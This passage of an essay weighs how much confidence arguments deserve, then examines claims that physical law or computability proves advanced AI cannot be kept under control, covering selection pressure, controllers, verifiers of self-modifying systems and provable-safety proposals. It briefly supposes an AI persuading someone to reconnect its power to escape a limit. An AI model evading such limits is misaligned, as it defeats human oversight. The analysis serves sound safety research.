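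Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would make black holes that could destroy the Earth. A 2008 safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano guarded better against a flawed argument by giving several in sequence. They argued first that any such black hole would evaporate quickly. If black holes didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge either, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies long ago, and those bodies have survived. If that argument also failed, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would already have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million.

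Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small can only be P(*X* | *A*), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues considered how low the risk would have to be for the collider to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance that the safety argument was flawed was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and they wanted more analysis before the collider ran. It began colliding protons in 2009 and has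 not destroyed the Earth, although by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning nobody could have observed any other outcome.

### Inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander brought the same idea to LessWrong in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines that an election model from the polling website FiveThirtyEight gives the incumbent a chance of winning of more than 999,999,999 in a billion. This is the confidence inside the argument. A reader's confidence from outside the argument should be much lower, because political scientists build confused models, programmers write bugs, and people who publish results swap the candidates' names, and each of these errors happens more often than one time in a billion.

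If 1 in 100 such models is worthless, and the incumbent has an even chance of winning when the model is worthless, the reader should be about 99.5% confident that the incumbent will win. Odds of 199 to 1 would be fair, but offering a billion to 1 would be reckless.

Readers mostly disagreed about how far to take this. Comments under Alexander's post discussed "Advancing Certainty", an earlier post on the forum that had defended very high confidence. One comment, "I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty", predicts that more of today's physical theories are wrong than the other person in the exchange would expect. It suggests settling the matter by having both people answer many factual questions, such as whether Canada is larger than the Mediterranean Sea, and scoring their stated confidence. This would expose ordinary overconfidence, but it would take hundreds of thousands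 of questions to distinguish a person who deserves a credence of 0.999999 from one who deserves 0.99999, and skill at geography may not carry over to physics.

A better reply is that an argument can fail without making its conclusion much less likely. Suppose someone holds one of 100 million lottery tickets and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the organisers have made a mistake. Hardly any such mistake would favour her ticket, so her chance of winning is about 1 in 100 million either way. Ord and colleagues accept this, citing Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery unless people could correctly predict probabilities below one in a million.

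So a probability can sometimes be lower than the rate at which arguments fail. That rate matters most when the answer would be very uncertain without the argument, as in an election. If a derivation ruling out perpetual motion turned out to be wrong, centuries of failed attempts to build such machines would still be evidence that perpetual motion is impossible, but the conclusion of an unfamiliar argument in a new field may have no other support.

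### How often measurements miss

Physicists publish numbers with stated uncertainties, so others can later check how often they were overconfident. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants, including the speed of light, with later, more accurate values. They found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. Psychologists see the same pattern when people are asked to give ranges for quantities they don't know.

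In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was off by about four times his stated uncertainty. His 1929 recommendation, 299,796 give or take 4, was much closer.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) did this on a far larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories, and at least five measurements of each quantity. He took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. If errors followed the bell curve and scientists judged their uncertainties correctly, the result would exceed 5 in about 6 pairs out of 10 million. The table shows how often it actually exceeded 5.

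| Measurements | Differ by more than 5 uncertainties | By more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% | 4.2% |
| Seven physical constants | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Expected from the bell curve | 0.00006% | about 10⁻²¹% |

Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, accounts for part of the figure for constants. But Bailey estimates that even when the most experienced national laboratories compared physical standards using similar methods, about 0.1% of results were off by more than 5 uncertainties. The causes he lists are often mundane. A German team published a value of the gravitational constant 50 uncertainties from the accepted one, and took eight years to trace the problem to a plausible but wrong assumption about part of the apparatus. At a collider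 near Geneva, current leaking from railway lines disturbed the magnets for years before anybody noticed.

These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who infers a probability like one in a billion from an error bar, but a much weaker reason to doubt conservation of energy. Birge's value was wrong by only about 0.005%, whereas physicists would have to have missed an effect of 10% for a wheel to return 110 joules for every 100 put in.

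### Errors that many tests share

Repeating a test doesn't help against a mistake that every repetition contains. Suppose a law is false, and each test of it has an even chance of revealing this. But suppose there is also a probability *s* that all the tests share some flaw that makes them pass regardless. The probability that *n* tests all pass is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1/2)ⁿ

If the law is true, all the tests pass with probability 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of the law is therefore 1 divided by the expression above, which can never exceed 1/*s*. With *s* at 1 in 1,000, ten successful tests give a ratio of about 506. Forty give almost exactly 1,000, so another million tests of the same kind would add practically nothing. Without the shared flaw, forty tests would have given a ratio of 1.1 trillion.

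Birge's mistake looks like a case of this. A rotating mirror in a mile-long vacuum pipe had given 299,774 kilometres per second, and a quite different method using electrical shutters gave 299,776. Each experiment had an uncertainty of more than 10 kilometres per second, so neither was badly wrong, but their agreement made the average seem much more precise than it was. Bailey finds that measurements in physics agree better when they are published close together in time, which suggests that physicists share methods or are influenced by what they expect to find. He warns that several measurements may agree and still all be somewhat wrong.

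Varying the tests can raise this limit. If a second group of tests has its own independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared flaw, the limit rises from a thousand to a million. The evidence for conservation of energy is varied in this way. It comes from calorimeters, cloud chambers, atomic clocks and power stations, and the flaws of a calorimeter are unlikely to affect a clock. But people carried out all these tests under conditions they could reach, so the tests can't rule out a failure under conditions nobody has tried.

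### Impossibility proofs that lost a premise

People can find no error in an argument's logic and still be misled by it for decades. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof about "hidden variables", extra facts about a particle that would determine the result of every measurement in advance. Quantum mechanics predicts only probabilities, and some physicists hoped that hidden variables would explain them. Many thought von Neumann had shown that no hidden-variable theory could work.

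One of von Neumann's premises was that for any two measurable quantities *R* and *S*, the average of *R* + *S* equals the average of *R* plus the average of *S*, even if nobody can measure the two together. Quantum states obey this rule. But hidden variables would give each quantity a definite value, and the average of a definite value is that value, so the premise requires the individual values to add up as well.

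John Bell showed in 1966 why that requirement is unreasonable. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along one axis gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along an axis at right angles to the first. Measuring the sum of the two, which requires a third arrangement of the apparatus, gives +√2 or −√2. Two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to either value. Hidden variables therefore fail von Neumann's test, but nobody had a good reason to impose it on them.

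Grete Hermann, a philosopher and mathematician who had studied under Emmy Noether, made essentially this criticism in 1935, but almost nobody noticed. David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, with the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, and even then physicists did not immediately go back to look for the weak premise.

Jeffrey Bub in 2010 and Dennis Dieks in 2017 defended von Neumann, arguing that he never claimed to exclude every possible hidden-variable theory. On their reading, he showed only that such a theory could not represent measurable quantities in the way quantum mechanics does, and Bohm's theory does not represent them that way. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in 2018 that von Neumann had overlooked something. If Bub and Dieks are right, readers made the mistake of taking a conditional result for an unconditional one, and anyone who relied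 on those readers' reports of the proof would still have been misled.

The Coleman–Mandula theorem of 1967 had a happier history. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under plausible assumptions about how particles scatter, the symmetries of space and time cannot mix with symmetries that relate different kinds of particle. They assumed that every symmetry has the usual mathematical form, in which the small steps that make it up, called generators, obey rules about *AB* − *BA*. This difference measures how much the order of two generators, *A* and *B*, matters.

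In the early 1970s several physicists developed supersymmetry, which relates particles of matter to those that carry forces. Some of its generators obey rules about the sum *AB* + *BA* rather than the difference *AB* − *BA*. Applying two such generators in succession can move a particle through space and time, the sort of mixing that the Coleman–Mandula theorem had seemed to forbid. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius proved a wider theorem that allows both kinds of generator and leaves supersymmetry as essentially the only exception. Experimenters have searched for the particles that supersymmetry predicts without finding them, but the mathematical exception is valid even if supersymmetry does not describe nature.

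Coleman and Mandula's proof is correct, but one of its premises failed. It hardly looked like a premise because it seemed to be simply what "symmetry" meant, so a reader who checked only the assumptions that sounded doubtful would have missed it.

### Proofs that have lasted

Wantzel's theorem about trisecting angles has stood since 1837, and it is easy to see why. A compass and an unmarked ruler can produce only lengths that one can reach from a length of 1 by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Someone who trisected an angle of 60 degrees could construct the length *x* = cos 20°, which satisfies

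8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0

The construction is impossible because no fraction solves this equation, and Wantzel showed that the solutions of a cubic equation of this type can't be expressed using only arithmetic and square roots.

The theorem that a compass and unmarked straightedge cannot trisect every angle has safe premises because they define the task, so trisecting an angle with a marked ruler does not refute it. Von Neumann's premise, however, was supposed to hold for any acceptable theory of the world. It could turn out to be false of the world, or another theorist could devise an acceptable theory that violates it.

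In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for trisecting the angle or for perpetual motion machines. It had no proof that either was impossible. Wantzel proved that trisection was impossible only in 1837, and physicists established conservation of energy only in the 1840s. The Academy was right both times, based on a long record of failure and some good theoretical reasons. Wantzel's proof removed the need to rely on the record of failed trisections. Conservation of energy added a powerful general reason to reject perpetual motion machines, but that law itself rests on experiments.

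These cases are famous ones, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of impossibility proofs fail. They do suggest checking for errors in premises about what any theory, machine or method must be like.

### What a computer can check

Computers can now remove most of the doubt about whether a proof's steps are valid. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check line by line. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, too many for any person to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct.

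They had checked that Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

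Checking the statement matters because a computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and says that, for natural numbers, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the roughly 400 that came without Lean code, three have since been retracted because of a sign error. That is a little under 1%, which is within the range that Ord and colleagues took from biomedical research, and people had only had a few weeks to look for mistakes.

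The checking program can have bugs too. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes how Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, in July 2026. A version of the separately written checker nanoda that was a week out of date also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had helped find several more bugs in Lean's checker, and that nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers evidently help, but their failures can coincide, as Bailey's laboratories also found.

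Lean's developers responded by proving that a checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The checker also needs a compiler that works properly, so a second version runs on different software. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used con-leche when the Riemann proof appeared. Both versions accepted the proof, and probably no other long argument has had its steps checked so thoroughly.

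In Ord and colleagues' terms, checking a calculation by computer pushes P(*C*) very close to 1 but doesn't change P(*T*) or P(*M* | *T*). Suppose an argument about a machine has a 0.3% chance of a calculation error, a 0.1% chance of a bad model and a 0.01% chance of a bad theory. The chance that something is wrong is about 0.41%. A perfect check of the calculation lowers it to 0.11%, and further checking by computer can't lower it any more.

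The Riemann hypothesis has no physical premises, so a proof of it leaves no physical assumption to test. Applying a mathematical result to the physical world does leave one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that engineers use for flowing fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had written its results out fully in Lean. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, but water consists of molecules, so it takes an experiment to find out whether water behaves as the equations predict in some extreme case.

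Lean could have checked von Neumann's proof and found no error. The rule about averages would have appeared in the theorem as a stated assumption, which might have helped more people notice what Hermann noticed. Ellen's proof about the wheel would take only a few lines, with conservation of energy as an assumption. Lean would also verify a proof that a wheel can run a mill forever if someone assumed that the wheel gains 10 joules with every turn.

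## Whether physical laws show that AI cannot be kept safe

Physicists can rule out a perpetual motion machine because it would break conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics. A permanently safe AI would not have to break either law, and Landry and Ellen don't claim that it would. Physical law supports only one of their premises. Most of the doubt about their conclusion comes from the other premises, which are about evolution, engineering and control.

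### The argument as a list of premises

Ellen gave the fullest version of the argument in his 2023 post. He calls the process "substrate-needs convergence", where a substrate is the physical material something is made of. By AGI he means machinery that maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts without further help from people. An economy that had automated every mine, factory and power station would count. His argument is roughly as follows.

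1. Parts wear out, nobody can copy them perfectly, and the machinery keeps learning new code, so its parts keep changing. (Physical law for the wear, engineering for the rest.)
2. Parts whose effects on their surroundings help to maintain or multiply them become more common. (Evolution.)
3. The conditions that artificial parts need lie outside the range that humans can survive. (Engineering.)
4. The machinery can detect, model and correct only a tiny part of its own effects, while selection works on all of them. (Control.)
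5. Conditions on Earth therefore shift until they kill everyone, whatever the designers intended. (Conclusion.)

Ellen draws two conclusions. The weaker one is that nobody can soundly guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below some acceptable percentage. The stronger one is that extinction becomes certain in the long run and nothing could prevent it. Premises 1 and 4 might be enough for the weaker conclusion, since a guarantee could be impossible even if the machinery would never harm anyone. The stronger conclusion needs all four premises. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the process would take less than 500 years.

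Premise 1 seems true, because no physical part lasts forever and cosmic rays already flip bits in computer memory. Premise 2 is close to a truism, because parts that cause their own replacement more often will spread if nothing else interferes. But the premise doesn't specify how strong this effect is.

Premise 3 is weaker. Ellen points out that people need roughly room temperature all their lives, whereas making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals. But a chip factory can run a furnace at 1,000 °C a few metres from workers at 20 °C. Ellen could answer that factories protect their workers only because people run them. He may be right, but then the premise depends on who controls the machinery, not just on what chips need.

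### The search for a formal version

Landry wrote his reasoning in an analytical language of his own, which few other researchers can follow. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, which announced an AI Safety Camp project led by Ellen, says that nobody had yet proved the claim in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises. Ellen's team aimed to do so with Anders Sandberg, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, who needed eight hours of conversation to get a clear picture of the model. The team hoped to draft a paper by April, but no finished paper seems to have appeared by late 2026.

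A hash function scrambles its input, so changing one letter of a long document changes about half the bits of the result. Sandberg proposed representing both the AI and the system that keeps it aligned as functions with adjustable complexity and "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they mix information. Mathematicians could then ask how hard it is to find rules that keep the output within a desired set. If an AI's actions had effects as scrambled as a hash, nobody could predict them without working through every step.

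Such a theorem would be worth having, but somebody would still have to show that the real world scrambles the effects that matter to people, and often it doesn't. Nobody can predict the individual paths of the roughly 10²⁷ molecules in a small room, but a thermostat with one sensor and one switch can still keep the room within a degree of the set temperature.

### How much control is enough

The thermostat also shows a problem with premise 4. It corrects almost none of what happens in the room, but this doesn't matter because it corrects the one thing people care about.

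*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists several theorems that limit control, including a rule that a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system only as far as its information about that system allows. Suppose the weather leaves a room in any of eight temperature bands each hour, with equal probability, and an air conditioner can shift the temperature up or down by a chosen number of bands. To return the room to the same band every time, the controller needs 3 bits of information an hour about the temperature, but none about individual molecules.

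Another theorem on their list is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In a summary of Yampolskiy's work on controllability, von Wendt and Ellen cite this theorem and add that people can't model a superintelligence. But Brcic and Yampolskiy note that it applies only to optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

Ellen expected an objection like the thermostat. He grants that machines can measure and control temperature and pressure, but says that countless other conditions matter too. The history of refrigerators supports this point. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because the gases seemed harmless, and nobody was checking their effect on the ozone layer. Two chemists worked out the danger in 1974, governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. People were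 able to correct this effect even after missing it for four decades. To support his stronger conclusion, Ellen has to show that some effect must eventually be both fatal and impossible to correct in time.

A made-up example suggests that either selection or correction could prevail. Suppose a harmful kind of part spreads slightly faster than the harmless kind, so the ratio of harmful to harmless parts grows by 1% each generation. If the ratio starts at one in a trillion, harmful parts will make up half the total after about 2,800 generations. Now suppose inspectors destroy 2% of the harmful parts in each generation. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, each generation, so it shrinks even though the inspectors miss 98% of the harmful parts.

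Ellen could reply that selection favours parts that inspectors can't recognise. His own example is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats and become the parasite's next hosts. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but can't get rid of it. This is a good reason to doubt that the inspectors would keep finding 2%, but no law of physics requires the figure to fall below 1%.

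### The comparison with a perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy made a simpler comparison on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that permanent safety means creating the most complex software ever, on the first try, with no bugs, and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from software doing something unintended to destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that the damage grows with a system's capabilities.

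His answer explains why a bug could be fatal, but not why every bug would be. In 2015, American regulators warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its electrical power if its generators' control units ran for 248 days without a restart, because a counter in the software would overflow. Airlines dealt with this by regularly switching the power off and on, so they could still fly the aircraft safely despite the bug.

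Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break arguments from Fridman's podcast into premises and sort them by type. They list the impossibility of perpetual motion as a factual premise of Yampolskiy's argument. The premise that connects it to AI is that permanent control is analogous to a perpetual safety machine, and they classify that premise as a definition. They don't judge whether his argument is sound. But if their classification is right, the physics adds nothing to the argument, because Yampolskiy could leave out perpetual motion and his points about bugs and self-modification would be just as strong.

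Ellen makes the comparison more carefully in *Designing for perpetual control*. A motion machine stops because it loses energy to its surroundings. A learning machine would keep running, but interacting with the world would gradually make it less able to run as its designers intended. Ellen accepts that no machine can outlast the universe's supply of usable energy. He treats the perpetual learning machine as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine that engineers use to think about real ones, and says the practical question covers hundreds of years.

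But physicists can measure energy, and the law of conservation of energy rules out any machine that creates it. Nobody has defined a measurable quantity called "potential to run as intended", and no known law requires it to decrease. The tendency toward disorder described by the second law of thermodynamics applies to isolated systems, and a machine with a power supply is not isolated. A refrigerator can keep milk cold for as long as it has electricity and somebody repairs it.

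The Earth isn't isolated either. It receives light from the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 kelvin, and radiates the same amount of energy into space at an average of about 255 kelvin. The outgoing radiation carries away more than 20 times as much entropy as the sunlight brings in. The Sun should last for about another five billion years.

Correcting errors also takes very little energy, although finding out which bits are wrong is harder. Suppose a machine stores 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) of safety-critical code, and one bit in a million flips each day. By Landauer's principle, resetting those billion bits takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹² joules at room temperature. If real electronics needed a million times as much, the total would still be only 3 millionths of a joule a day.

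Living things have preserved some of their parts for a very long time. Histone H4, a protein that DNA winds around, is a chain of 102 amino acids. The pea and cow versions differ in only two of them, although their last common ancestor lived more than a billion years ago. Selection kept the protein nearly unchanged because most changes to it harm the cell.

Ellen could say that this supports him, since selection preserved what the organism needed, and a self-sufficient machine wouldn't need people. To keep such a machine safe, its designers might have to build it so that it can't function without the parts that protect people, as a cell can't function without its histones. Nobody knows how to do this for an advanced AI, but neither conservation of energy nor the second law forbids it.

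A commenter on Ellen's post points out that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic applies to humanity's control over itself. The commenter still worries that both humanity and a population of AIs could destroy themselves. But if the comparison with perpetual motion proved that a safe AI is impossible, it would presumably prove the same about a safe human civilisation, and hardly anyone claims to be certain of that.

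### Correcting errors by majority vote

In 1956 John von Neumann published a way to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In its simplest form, three copies of a part do the same job and the machine follows the majority. If each copy fails independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong when two or three copies fail, which has probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* at 1%, this is about 0.03%. Taking another majority vote among three such groups lowers it to about 3 in 10 million. These figures assume that the vote counters never fail. Von Neumann showed that a machine can still be reliable if the vote counters are faulty too, provided they fail rarely enough.

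Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, put a similar idea to Ellen in the comments on the 2023 post. He thought a superintelligence might keep itself stable for aeons with massively redundant safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. Ellen replied that redundancy works in fields like aviation, where conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what they have to protect, but that a machine that keeps learning will function in ways the original safeguards were not designed for.

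In von Neumann's terms, the errors would be neither independent nor easy to see. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that something makes all the copies fail together. The majority vote is then wrong about 0.13% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring the error rate below 0.1%. If all the copies give the same wrong answer, comparing their votes won't reveal the error.

Voting also protects a machine only from changing, but a learning machine is supposed to change. One solution is to let some parts change and protect the rest, as the human immune system does. When certain white blood cells meet an infection, they mutate their antibody genes about a million times faster than normal, while most of their other genes stay nearly unchanged. This process sometimes mutates the wrong gene, which can cause lymphoma. So the body can combine learning with stability, but without a guarantee against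 errors.

### Practical and logical impossibility

Porter thought the pressure Ellen describes was real and worth studying, but he didn't see why it had to prevail. Societies sometimes resist such pressures for a long time, as Hindus in India have by refusing to eat cows. He concluded that the argument could at best show that the problem is unsolvable in practice, and that calling it logically unsolvable made a valuable idea less convincing.

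He also said that toy worlds where control works are easy to describe. In a world with one machine, one dangerous part and a sensor that detects everything, the machine could watch that part. Such a world is logically possible, so logic alone can't rule out control. Ellen needs facts about the real world that would make any possible controller fail, however capable.

Ellen answered with premise 4, which he calls a fundamental inequality. Another reader of the exchange thought he had asserted this more than proved it. Ellen then asked critics to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model. But a critic of an impossibility proof only has to find a gap in it, and doesn't need to show how to solve the problem.

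Ellen also told Porter that a safety problem that can't be solved in practice would be reason enough to restrict AI development. If that is right, he doesn't need to claim that solving it is strictly impossible to support the policy he wants.

### What the computability results show

Computer scientists have proved some limits on checking software that are as firm as Wantzel's theorem about trisecting angles. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) explains one of them with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test the even numbers in turn and do something forbidden if it ever found an exception. It would be safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. Running the program would eventually reveal any violation, but a million harmless steps don't show that the next one will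 be harmless.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none do. To see why, suppose a verifier could correctly label every program safe or unsafe. A programmer could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if labeled safe and behaves well if labeled unsafe, so the verifier would be wrong either way.

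No new observation will overturn these theorems. But they apply to a verifier that must judge every program correctly, and a cautious verifier can instead reject any program it can't prove safe. It will reject some safe programs, including the Goldbach program if the conjecture is true, but it will never accept a dangerous one. Pérez-Acle says that the theorem neither shows that AI agents in use will fail nor gives a probability of harm. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggested that the difficulty arises from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones.

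Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) begin from Rice's theorem and reach a hopeful conclusion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explains that designers can start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This gives infinitely many AIs with proofs of alignment.

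In one of their designs, a second program judges each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. This works even if nobody understands the AI that produced the output, as long as that AI always stops and gives an answer. But the designers still have to write the judge, which may be the hardest part of the problem. A judge of outputs might also miss the slow physical side effects that worry Ellen.

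Checking every possible input in advance is usually hopeless. Even an input of 300 bits, or about 40 letters, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt helps with only one fixed system at a time. No algorithm can tell, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. This is probably the closest anyone has come to formalizing Ellen's worry about self-modification. The paper concludes that only systems whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Having one AGI supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor is just as hard to verify.

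*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a similar theorem about certifying improvements, which it acknowledges is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It adds that no general procedure can reliably find even one improvement among a program's proposals, because the program can generate proposals that depend on the procedure's own decision. Like the other results, this one is about a procedure that has to work in every case.

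A designer can choose an easier case. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two kinds of gate for an AI that repeatedly proposes changes to itself. The first predicts from a change's features whether it is safe, and the second accepts only changes that it can prove safe. If safe and dangerous changes look alike, the first gate has to become ever stricter to keep the total risk limited. In Scrivens's example, with a limit of one expected mistake over a million proposals, the first gate could accept at most about 87 good changes, while the second could accept about 500,000.

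A proof of this kind can be simple. Suppose a robot's path stays 2 metres from an obstacle, and changing its settings by one unit moves the path by at most 4 metres. Any change of less than half a unit is then safe. The robot can keep adjusting its behaviour within that limit and the proof still holds, so Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion can't apply to every system that changes. He could reply that a robot with such limits is not general, and he describes proof requirements like this as a sacrifice of generality. "Stays clear of the obstacle" is also much easier to define than "does not cause human extinction".

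Yampolskiy's conclusion is broader than his proof supports. He imagines giving the order "Disobey!" to an AI under explicit control, meaning one that carries out orders literally. Obeying the order would mean disobeying it, and vice versa. Brcic and Yampolskiy admit that this rules out only explicit control in degenerate conditions, and that the same proof applies to controlling people and to self-control. Armies still function even though soldiers couldn't carry out that order either.

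Von Wendt and Ellen nevertheless write in their summary that "no such design is possible". For systems that interpret orders using common sense or guesses about what people intend, they say only that these trade control against safety and guarantee neither. One commenter objected that this does not support the claim that no such system could work. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, similarly argues that complete control is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, a degree of control that people have never had over dogs.

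Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever have a 100% guarantee of safety, though probabilistic guarantees are attainable. An AI could still be safe without such a guarantee, just as a bridge can stand for centuries without a proof that it will. One of their reasons is that people live in a physical world "for which we do not even know the axioms". This reason also supports Christiano's case against Landry, because without knowing those axioms, nobody can be 100% certain that safe AI is physically impossible.

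### Where the doubt lies

Some invented credences show how little the dispute over physical laws matters here. Each one assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Illustrative credence |
|---|---|
| The physical laws hold | 0.999999 |
| The machinery's parts keep changing | 0.99 |
| Selection favours whatever sustains the parts | 0.9 |
| Those conditions are lethal to humans | 0.7 |
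| Control can't keep up | 0.5 |

Multiplying these gives a credence of about 0.31 that all the premises are true. If the conclusion follows from them, this is also the credence that the argument is sound. Raising the credence in the laws to exactly 1, as Landry wants, would increase the result by about 0.0000003. Raising the credence in the last premise from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase it by about 0.06.

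A reader much more sympathetic to Ellen might give each of the last four premises a probability of 0.99. The combined probability would then be about 0.96, and uncertainty about the physical laws would account for only about one part in 40,000 of the remaining doubt. Landry and Christiano spent much of their exchange on the premise about these laws, although it contributes the least doubt.

Under the soundness formula, the probability of extinction is 0.31 plus the chance that the argument is unsound and the machinery kills everyone anyway. If the machinery has a one-half chance of killing everyone when the argument is unsound, the total is about 0.66 (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5).

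### Using physical law to guarantee safety

Some researchers instead use physical law to argue that AI can be kept safe. In a 2023 paper, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people can control even a superintelligence, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want developers to build AI and its hardware to provably meet requirements set by people, with proofs that a simple program can check. In an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tegmark described a similar hope for safety-critical systems as "very much the physics mindset".

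Some of the interest in guarantees comes from doubts about current methods. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme document from a British research agency, says developers can't rely on those methods, even in combination, to ensure safety.

Conservation of energy can provide a simple guarantee of this kind. A computer that needs 100 watts and has only a battery with a million joules must stop within 10,000 seconds (under three hours), however clever its software is. This guarantee is as secure as the ban on perpetual motion machines of the first kind. But it assumes that no other energy reaches the computer, and Kant's philosopher made a similar assumption when he forgot that burning wood takes in oxygen. It also doesn't limit what the computer does before the battery runs out, and the computer might persuade somebody to connect it to another power source in that time.

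In a broader criticism on LessWrong in 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that people often lack the models such proofs need. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for instance, would require a detailed model of the human body, which nobody has. People would also have to keep inspecting the actual machines, because a proof about a chip's design doesn't show that a particular chip matches that design.

In computer security, for example, researchers finished proving in 2009 that the core of an operating system called seL4 does what its specification says. In 2018 other researchers revealed that many processors could leak secrets because they carry out some instructions before it is clear whether those instructions are needed. The proof was still valid, but it could not rule out such leaks because its model of the processor left this behaviour out.

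Tegmark and Omohundro rely on physical law in much the same way as Landry, and in both arguments the law is the most secure part. But Tegmark and Omohundro have an easier task in one respect, because they need only one design that works and can choose a simple one whose premises are easier to check, whereas Landry has to rule out every design. They would still need a definition of harm that a program can check, and nobody has written one that covers every way an AI might cause human extinction.

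## Whether the remaining doubt changes a decision

A reader might finish the argument about selection and control 91% confident that nobody could keep self-sufficient AI safe, while Landry is 100% confident. Unless they value the possible futures very differently, they should probably still agree on whether developers should build it.

### Building or stopping

Let *S* be the value of a future without such AI, and *V* the value of a future in which people build it and keep it safe. Extinction counts as 0. If *q* is the chance that control succeeds, building is worth *q* × *V* on average, so it beats stopping only if

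*q* > *S* ÷ *V*

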